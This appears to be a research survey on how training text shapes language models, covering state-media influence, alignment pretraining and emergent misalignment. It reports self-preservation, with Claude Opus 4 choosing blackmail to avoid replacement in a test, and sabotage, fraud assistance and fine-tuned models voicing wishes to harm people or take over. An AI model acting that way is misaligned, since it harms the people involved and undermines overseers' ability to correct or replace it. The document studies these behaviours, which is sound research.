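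GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a base model that had the same fine-tuning but no extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, each version's answer would be more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's about half the time. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

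The table describes the corpora and summarises the answers to one question after 64,000 examples.

| Extra pretraining | Matched to scripted news by | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | – | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Topic, year and length | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
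| General Chinese web text | Length | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it |

The effect of training on the general web text gives some idea of how far training on any Chinese text shifts the answers. The researchers had removed documents that overlapped noticeably with the state-coordinated collections, but censorship and official vocabulary also affect the rest of the Chinese web.

The other state-controlled news differed from the web text in both subject mix and source. Any difference in their effects therefore combines the effect of state control with the effects of training on news and on text about politics.

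The most informative comparison is between scripted news and other state-controlled news, because both came from the same 46 newspapers and covered similar topics in the same years. The scripted articles had a larger effect, which suggests that the government's own text has an influence beyond that of ordinary Chinese journalism. But the topic categories were broad, such as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have been more often about subjects on which the government wants praise.

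None of the corpora consisted of Chinese-language news from outside the mainland's system of control, such as Taiwanese newspapers. The experiment can therefore measure only the additional effect of scripting, not the total effect of state control.

Here the model was trained on newspaper articles, and the change in stance appeared in its answers to questions, a different kind of text, although the subject was still politics. Chalkidis and Brandl's experiment with party speeches had not clearly tested whether a change in stance carries over from one kind of text to another.

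The stance also appeared in answers in other languages. After Chinese, the effect was strongest in Japanese and then Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than Japanese does. Answers in English shifted less than those in Chinese. The mixture formula gives little reason to expect Chinese news to affect answers to Japanese questions, so the result suggests that the effect spreads through parameters the languages share. Answers about countries other than China changed much less.

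The main finding held when GPT-4o rated each answer separately and when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. Some answers fit the pattern less well. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, all four versions said they were at least somewhat fair, and the one trained on general web text wrongly described a multi-party system.

The effect could be very different in size in commercial models. The state-coordinated text came near the end of Llama's training, and later text tends to have more influence. In the scripted condition, all the extra text was state-coordinated, compared with 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Fine-tuning on a Chinese translation of the instructions weakened the effect, so later training can partly offset it.

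### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text in a similar way, they should be more favourable to China's government when people ask about it in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which was originally in Chinese.

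For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, although the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. For questions about China, the answer originally written in Chinese was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Chinese prompts also often produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but did not consistently do so for the United States or the United Kingdom. Correcting the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings made little difference to the results.

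The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. This is some evidence that ordinary users encounter the difference, but little evidence about its cause. Waight and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics, and many of those ask for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

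A government can influence a model through its training data or by regulating its developer. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer is subject to Chinese regulation, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o in 99% of comparisons, in English as well as Chinese.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This condition makes it more likely that a country's own media supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in its main language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

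The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, particularly with Claude, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

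A gap between the answer in English and the answer in the national language could come from either language. For example, English-language writing may be unusually critical of authoritarian governments, which would make the answer in the national language look favourable. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

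They also asked the models about the United States and China in all the national languages. If models were simply more positive in the languages of countries with little press freedom, they should also have been more positive about these two countries in those languages. They generally were not, although they were somewhat more favourable towards China.

### Other explanations for the language gap

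Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment provides direct causal evidence. The first two show that state-coordinated text is in an open dataset and very probably in commercial training data. The audits show that commercial models answer differently in different languages. No study tests whether removing the text from a commercial model's training data eliminates this difference.

Public opinion could also explain the Chinese results, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to their government than people who write about it in English, even when they copy nothing from official sources. The Llama experiment is consistent with this, since general web text also made the answers more favourable. But patriotism alone does not easily explain the 37-country results, because people in countries with a free press are presumably patriotic too.

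Censorship could also produce the gap by removing criticism from the web. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control of the media, so this possibility does not weaken their general conclusion. It still matters to developers, because deleting scripted articles from a training set would not restore the missing criticism.

Instruction tuning may also differ between languages, and outside researchers cannot inspect it. In the comparison between countries, press freedom also tends to correlate with wealth, democracy and perhaps the amount of text available online. The questions about the United States and China make a general language effect less likely, but they do not rule out every such difference. Only ten of the 37 countries were in the two lowest press freedom categories.

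### Results for newer models

The audits in the paper used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on later ones. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the companion website, covers the phrase-completion test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Max. These models generally completed more phrases than the older ones, and they still completed state-coordinated phrases at higher rates than general web phrases.

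Changes to the method make it hard to know how much memorisation has increased. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring method also searches the whole output for the best match, instead of comparing only its beginning, so a longer output has more chances to match. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within one model is more reliable, because both went through the same procedure.

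The other replications agreed with the original results. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the national language was −0.89.

### State media from 136 countries

China's system of scripted news is unusually easy to trace, and the web has a great deal of other Chinese text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that covers state media much more widely, with 118 million articles in 114 languages. All the articles come from FineWeb and its multilingual successor FineWeb-2, two open pretraining datasets.

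The researchers used a database of state media outlets to identify articles by web address. "State media" here includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the dataset also records whether the government controls each outlet's editorial decisions. The table shows some of the languages in which state media make up the largest share of FineWeb-2.

| Language | State media as % of all pages | % of those pages from controlled outlets |
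|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

A high share of state media pages does not necessarily mean that one government dominates. The dataset classes all Chinese outlets as controlled, so the 41.5% of Uyghur state media pages not classed as controlled must come from other countries' outlets. In Māori and Norwegian Nynorsk, the state media are independent public broadcasters.

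The share for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in CulturaX. The datasets and methods both differ. Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas most of the matches in CulturaX were on other sites. Li and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how far official wording has spread, in other languages as well as Chinese.

State media make up well under 1% of English pages, but the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest rise happened mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, which sharply reduced their pages in the data. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

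### Retrieving state media at the time of the question

State media can also influence a model that never trained on them. Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Li and colleagues tested its effect with 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, asked in English and the claimants' languages. The sources in the dataset describe such disputes very differently. For example, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it.

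Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the questions with different sets of articles supplied as context. In one condition, a question in Russian came only with articles from Russian outlets. In another, it came with articles from the state media of every country that claimed the territory.

Articles from one country moved the models' answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments mainly aim at foreign readers. Li and colleagues suggest that these articles may be more one-sided, or that the models may accept claims in English more readily. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

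The researchers also measured how often answers in English agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media articles reduced agreement in eight of 16 combinations of model and retrieval method, and increased it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased it in seven of eight, but this test favours Wikipedia because the answers were also scored against it.

Because the researchers chose the articles, these results are causal. However, they concern text in the model's prompt, so they are not evidence about pretraining. A developer who removed state media from the training data could still reintroduce it through a search tool.

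### Companies, religious bodies and vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues argue that any large institution, such as a company, interest group or religious denomination, could influence models through the text it makes available. They expect the influence to be strongest when the institution produces much of the text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country.

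One test of part of this idea used childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were asked, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a particular dose. When the national recommendation differed from the American one, the models fell back on the American age 51 to 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the national recommendation when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country.

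Health ministries are also part of the state, so this result does not directly support the extension to companies or churches. The closest evidence on religious bodies comes from translation. In many small languages, the Bible and the magazines of the Jehovah's Witnesses meet the conditions on quantity and consistent wording, and models trained on scripture insert biblical scenes into everyday sentences. But the Guarani Mbya and Kiriol experiments measured translation quality and traces of scripture, not whether the models had become more favourable to a church.

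## Fiction and commentary about AI in training data

Text about AI systems could influence a language model more directly than text about a government, because it describes how something like the model behaves. Science fiction has many machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and researchers and journalists often discuss whether real systems might do the same. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a post on X that it believed the "original source" of Claude's blackmail threats was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

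In a test scenario described by Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 learned that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the decision was having an affair. The testers left it only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short public account of the research, Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

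### Anthropic's evidence about the source

*Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), considers three explanations for the model's bad behaviour. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Alternatively, safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model acted on its own, using software tools.

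They suggest that the model treats the test prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it by predicting what an AI character would do. In the mixture formula, such a prompt would increase the weight on stories about AI.

Two experiments bear on this explanation. In the first, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour decreased slightly and then levelled off, so this training was probably not its source. However, the scaled-down version concentrated on safety data, so it is weaker evidence on whether training for other abilities contributed.

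The second experiment changed the name of the AI in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The effect of safety training apparently depended partly on the name Claude, and without that name the model reverted to worse behaviour. The experiment doesn't show where the model learned that behaviour. It could have come from science fiction, from articles predicting that AI would act this way, or from thrillers in which people blackmail each other.

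According to the technical report, Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe training a model without those stories or tracing the blackmail to particular documents. The post on X attributes the behaviour to internet text more broadly, which would include commentary as well as fiction.

### Training that reduced the blackmail rate

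The evidence that new training text can change the behaviour is much better. Kutasov and colleagues tried training on both conversations and documents. Many of the documents were about Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The table gives the rates of misbehaviour before and after each kind of training. The first four rows are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and the last two cover blackmail only.

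| Added training text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similar test scenarios in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories | 65% | 19% |
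| A varied set of constitution documents, including some stories (over 300 million tokens) | over 60% | 25% |

The starting rates differ because the experiments used different models and tests, so the table does not show that advice works better than documents.

In the advice conversations, unlike in the tests, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

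The researchers also tested stories separately. They gave a model the constitution and asked for stories about a superintelligent AI that follows it. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although they were not written to address blackmail or the other tests. The models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned the right answer from discussion of it. Newer Claude models could have, and some may recognise the test.

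The benefit persisted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

These results show that documents can change how a model acts, but they are weak evidence about what caused the blackmail. The advice conversations contained no stories about AI and still nearly eliminated misbehaviour. If a successful remedy identified the cause, the evidence would be as strong for a lack of ethical advice in the training data as for science fiction.

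A model that scores zero for blackmail can still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of misbehaviour by frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

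### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Finding the source requires changing the text a model sees in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents in a stage called *midtraining*.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For a second model, they removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two further models received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One set of these documents showed AI systems behaving as their developers would want (aligned), and the other showed them behaving otherwise (misaligned).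 Language models wrote both sets as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries.

To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks.

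The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning. The models were told that they were an AI. For two of the models, synthetic documents appeared only at the end of pretraining, where they made up half of an extra 1 billion tokens.

| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
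| Ordinary data | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

The main result is the fall from 45% to 9% when the researchers added aligned documents throughout training. A similar fall on the textbook questions means the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios, although those questions had the same format and dealt with similar subjects. The models differed only slightly on a general personality test, and the researchers conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect.

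A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, which is close to what a model with no preference would do, so it is not good evidence that the model had learned to misbehave. After late training on misaligned documents, the rate was 73.5%, which is clearer evidence that text about AI can make a model choose badly.

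Much of the benefit of aligned documents remained after fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But this later training was a mild test, because its safety examples mainly concerned harmful requests from users, while the evaluation questions were about deception and power-seeking by AI. It also included no reinforcement learning of the kind companies now use.

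The effect of misaligned documents depended on when the model saw them. After fine-tuning, a model that saw them late in training behaved somewhat worse than the ordinary one, but a model that saw them throughout training behaved better. It made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They could not explain why this model's misaligned choices had already fallen early in midtraining, while it was still receiving such documents. They trained only one model of each kind, so chance may have contributed to these differences.

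This experiment gives Anthropic's explanation some support. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, and a gap of about 10 percentage points remained on the article questions after fine-tuning. But spreading documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining, which most directly imitates a corpus full of them, produced a better-behaved model in the end. The filter also removed fiction, commentary and ordinary articles about AI together, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. And the models only chose between two written options, which is much simpler than deciding to blackmail someone during a long task.

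Filtering made little further difference once a model had been trained on aligned documents. With aligned documents throughout training, the fine-tuned models chose the misaligned action 10.6% of the time with filtering and 12.4% without it. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Storytelling in a web corpus

Anthropic's explanation gives stories a special role, but a developer could not isolate stories simply by separating novels from everything else. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) examines Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens. The researchers measured 12 features of storytelling in about 13 million short passages, using classifiers trained on a language model's ratings and checked against human ratings. The features include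 conflict, sensory detail, causal links between events, and focalisation (how far a text presents events from a character's point of view).

Focalisation was high in creative writing, but also in personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Passages from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, scored high on focalisation and conflict and lower on references to particular times. Wikipedia had the opposite pattern. Texts with the same format label varied 89% as much as the whole corpus, and texts from the same source 96% as much. A corpus without novels would therefore still contain a lot of storytelling, and the storytelling in novels is not uniform.

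The survey did not measure how stories portray AI, and Johnson and colleagues state that it does not link narrative to model behaviour. They also selected mostly passages that looked like narrative, so their figures do not show how common storytelling is in Dolma.

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose that models absorb plot patterns, such as conflict that builds to a resolution, and reproduce them in long conversations. They base this hypothesis on a literature review, and acknowledge that it would be hard to attribute such behaviour to stories in the original corpus because later training reshapes models so thoroughly.

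### Separating genre from content

A story about a murderous computer differs from an encyclopedia article in both its genre and what it says about AI, so if training on the story changes a model's behaviour, either difference could be the cause. Roland and So's finding that novels changed BERT's predictions in Wikipedia text has the same problem, because the novels also had different subjects. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to keep the content the same and change only the kind of document.

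In an additional experiment using filtered data, Tice and colleagues compared their aligned documents with two collections of fiction, each added during midtraining. One consisted of 5,219 rewritten public-domain works, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol, and the researchers later told the model that it was this being. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on such stories, explains that if a model already associates AI with betrayal, giving it a new identity might be easier than outweighing all the existing stories.

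Both collections of fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the aligned documents did. The aligned documents, some of which were themselves science fiction, described the same high-stakes situations as the questions, but most of the stories did not. Much of the text in the stories was also about plot, scenery and other characters. Any of these differences could explain the stories' weaker effect.

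Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their constitution documents reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories depicted ordinary but difficult conversations and described how the AI character handled criticism or set boundaries. The researchers do not know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered or any stories about a kind AI would have worked. The stories also added both new content and more training text, so we cannot tell whether the fiction format itself caused the improvement.

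In another comparison, Kutasov and colleagues kept the content nearly constant by turning each constitution document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the model replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. This is good evidence that format affects what a model learns, but the comparison did not test genres of document against each other. Blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts were among the most effective documents overall, but the document types they compared also made different claims about Claude or AI.

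Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made a similar comparison with text about animal welfare. Llama 3.1 scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning after training on about 3,000 documents, and 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. But the model learned from about 27 times as many tokens in the documents, because it was trained only on the answers in the question-and-answer data. The documents' advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The effect was much less durable than the one Tice and colleagues found, though the studies differ in scale and almost every other respect.

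In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) kept claims the same and changed only whether the training documents presented them as true. Models came to believe the claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, even when the documents flagged them as false. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted when the documents were presented as fictitious. The effect extended to documents meant as warnings, so articles warning about dangerous AI might teach the behaviour they describe.

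A fictional label therefore may not prevent a model from learning what a text says. But adding such a label does not make a document read like a novel, and a model may recognise real fiction from other clues. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed its claims significantly less when it was attributed to a known fiction author. Both experiments concern factual beliefs, so neither shows whether genre changes how a model acts.

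Tests run immediately after training on stories could also miss some of their effects. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on encyclopedia-style articles and stories about invented characters, each of whom had two unrelated traits. One character, for example, was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. Training on these documents alone produced no visible change in the models. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models to show only the first trait of each character, the second appeared in 23 to 93% of responses. The articles and stories were mixed together, so it is unknown whether either genre alone would have had this effect.

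None of these experiments settles whether genre matters apart from content. A direct test would train one model on a short story, another on a news report and a third on an essay, all describing the same decision by the same AI. The documents would need to match in length and in how much information they give about what the AI does and why. Matching length alone would not be enough, because the story would probably devote fewer of its words to the decision.

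## Small fine-tuning sets that change behaviour on unrelated prompts

Tice and colleagues added documents about AI to pretraining and tested their models with questions about AI. A much smaller fine-tuning set can change a model's answers on subjects that the set doesn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

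*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original experiment produced misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17 and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned. When the models were trained on sound answers about the same subjects, the figure never exceeded 0.5%, so the harmful content caused the change.

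### The persona account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Putting security flaws into code unasked suggests a malicious character, who would also behave badly in other matters. The same reasoning applies to harmless data. A model trained to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

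This account has the form of the mixture formula, with a kind of author, a, in place of the kind of text:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of author, and fine-tuning changes how much weight it gives each one. Suppose that the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious author is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure answer in the fine-tuning set. By Bayes' rule, each example doubles the odds, so after ten examples they are 1,024 to 99, and the malicious author has a weight of 91%. But if the user asks for insecure code, a helpful author would write it too, and the odds hardly change. Experiments agree with this prediction, as the broad misalignment largely disappears when the training prompts request insecure code or present it as material for a security course.

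Evidence from inside the models also supports the account. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger after harmful fine-tuning. In pretraining text, the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it increases misalignment, and weakening it reduces misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

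However, the formula does not describe fine-tuning exactly. Under it, thousands of harmful examples would give the malicious author practically all the weight, yet most of the models' answers remain acceptable. It also doesn't explain why the models don't just learn a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, that general misbehaviour has a lower loss on the training data and is a more stable solution than the narrow rule.

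### Prompts close to the training data and far from it

The account leaves open how much the prompt matters. If fine-tuning gave the assistant the same new character on every prompt, harm should not depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. If the weight on each author varies with the prompt, as p(a | x) allows, harm should be greatest on prompts similar to that data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were more distant from the fine-tuning data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure this distance for each of 822 chatbot prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups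 of up to 20 and reported the correlation for the layer where it was strongest.

They then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models made malicious by a prompt that either told them to be evil or showed them eight harmful answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
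| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. Olmo is an exception, because telling it to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results are evidence against fine-tuning changing the model's whole character, but not against a persona account in which the prompt affects which author the model imitates.

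The evidence about requested insecure code is also harder to interpret because misalignment can depend on the prompt. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which models seemed aligned on general tests after common remedies, including changes to the training prompts, but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training examples while keeping their content the same. In one conversation, a user asks what music the model likes, and it says it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". In the code version, the model writes a function that returns the same sentence. The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational format. This experiment separates form from content better than the experiments with stories about AI did. However, the test questions were also conversational,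 so the result may reflect similarity between training and test rather than anything special about advice.

The form of the text also mattered in work by Vetter and colleagues, who searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion posts. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents, lightly edited and presented as the model's answers, produced at most 4.6% misaligned responses and often made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8%, with far less incoherence. In Gemma 3, such pairs produced 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents, so the content contributed too. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character learned in pretraining to the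 assistant's role, and that training on a villain's words from a web page does this poorly. But they could not separate the effect of the answer format from that of machine-written phrasing.

### A line between in-domain and out-of-domain rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a trained behaviour spreads. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, and studied an "unsafe" persona that gives dangerous advice and a "sycophantic" one that agrees with whatever the user believes. A domain is a subject, such as medicine or cooking. The *in-domain rate* is the share of answers that show the persona on the subject used in training, and the *out-of-domain rate* is the share on a subject absent from training. Another language model judged the answers.

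The researchers fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and varied settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). They compared the two rates on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the standard bell curve. The probit of p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the rates approximately followed a straight line:

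Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope, β, is how much the out-of-domain value changes when the in-domain value rises by 1. On a hypothetical line with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, in-domain rates of 50%, 84% and 97.7% correspond to out-of-domain rates of about 31%, 54% and 76%.

For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. The wide range of learning rates probably helped, because some models learned almost nothing and others learned the persona thoroughly. Predicting the fifth model from a line fitted to the other four was a harder test. For the unsafe persona, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In seven of 50 cases, the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's own average. For sycophancy, the median was 94%. OLMo fitted least well in some cases. Its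 slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

Weight decay and LoRA, two standard methods of restraining training, reduced the spread of the trained behaviour mainly by making the model learn less. Weight decay discourages large parameter values, and LoRA trains a small set of added parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13.

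Mukherjee and colleagues took the idea of the linear relation from earlier work on classifiers, whose accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data follows the same kind of line. The relation therefore doesn't particularly support the persona account over ordinary generalisation. All the unsafe tests also involved advice, which is closer to the training data than a question about ruling the world. The choice of judge had a large effect on the rates. Of the same medical and DIY answers, 25.4% were unsafe by the researchers' criteria and 4.3% were misaligned by those from the original work on emergent misalignment, though the linear relation held under both.

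### Changing the slope by choosing layers

These models process text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers. When the researchers updated only three consecutive layers, the slope for unsafe advice was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. From medicine to DIY, for example, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three.

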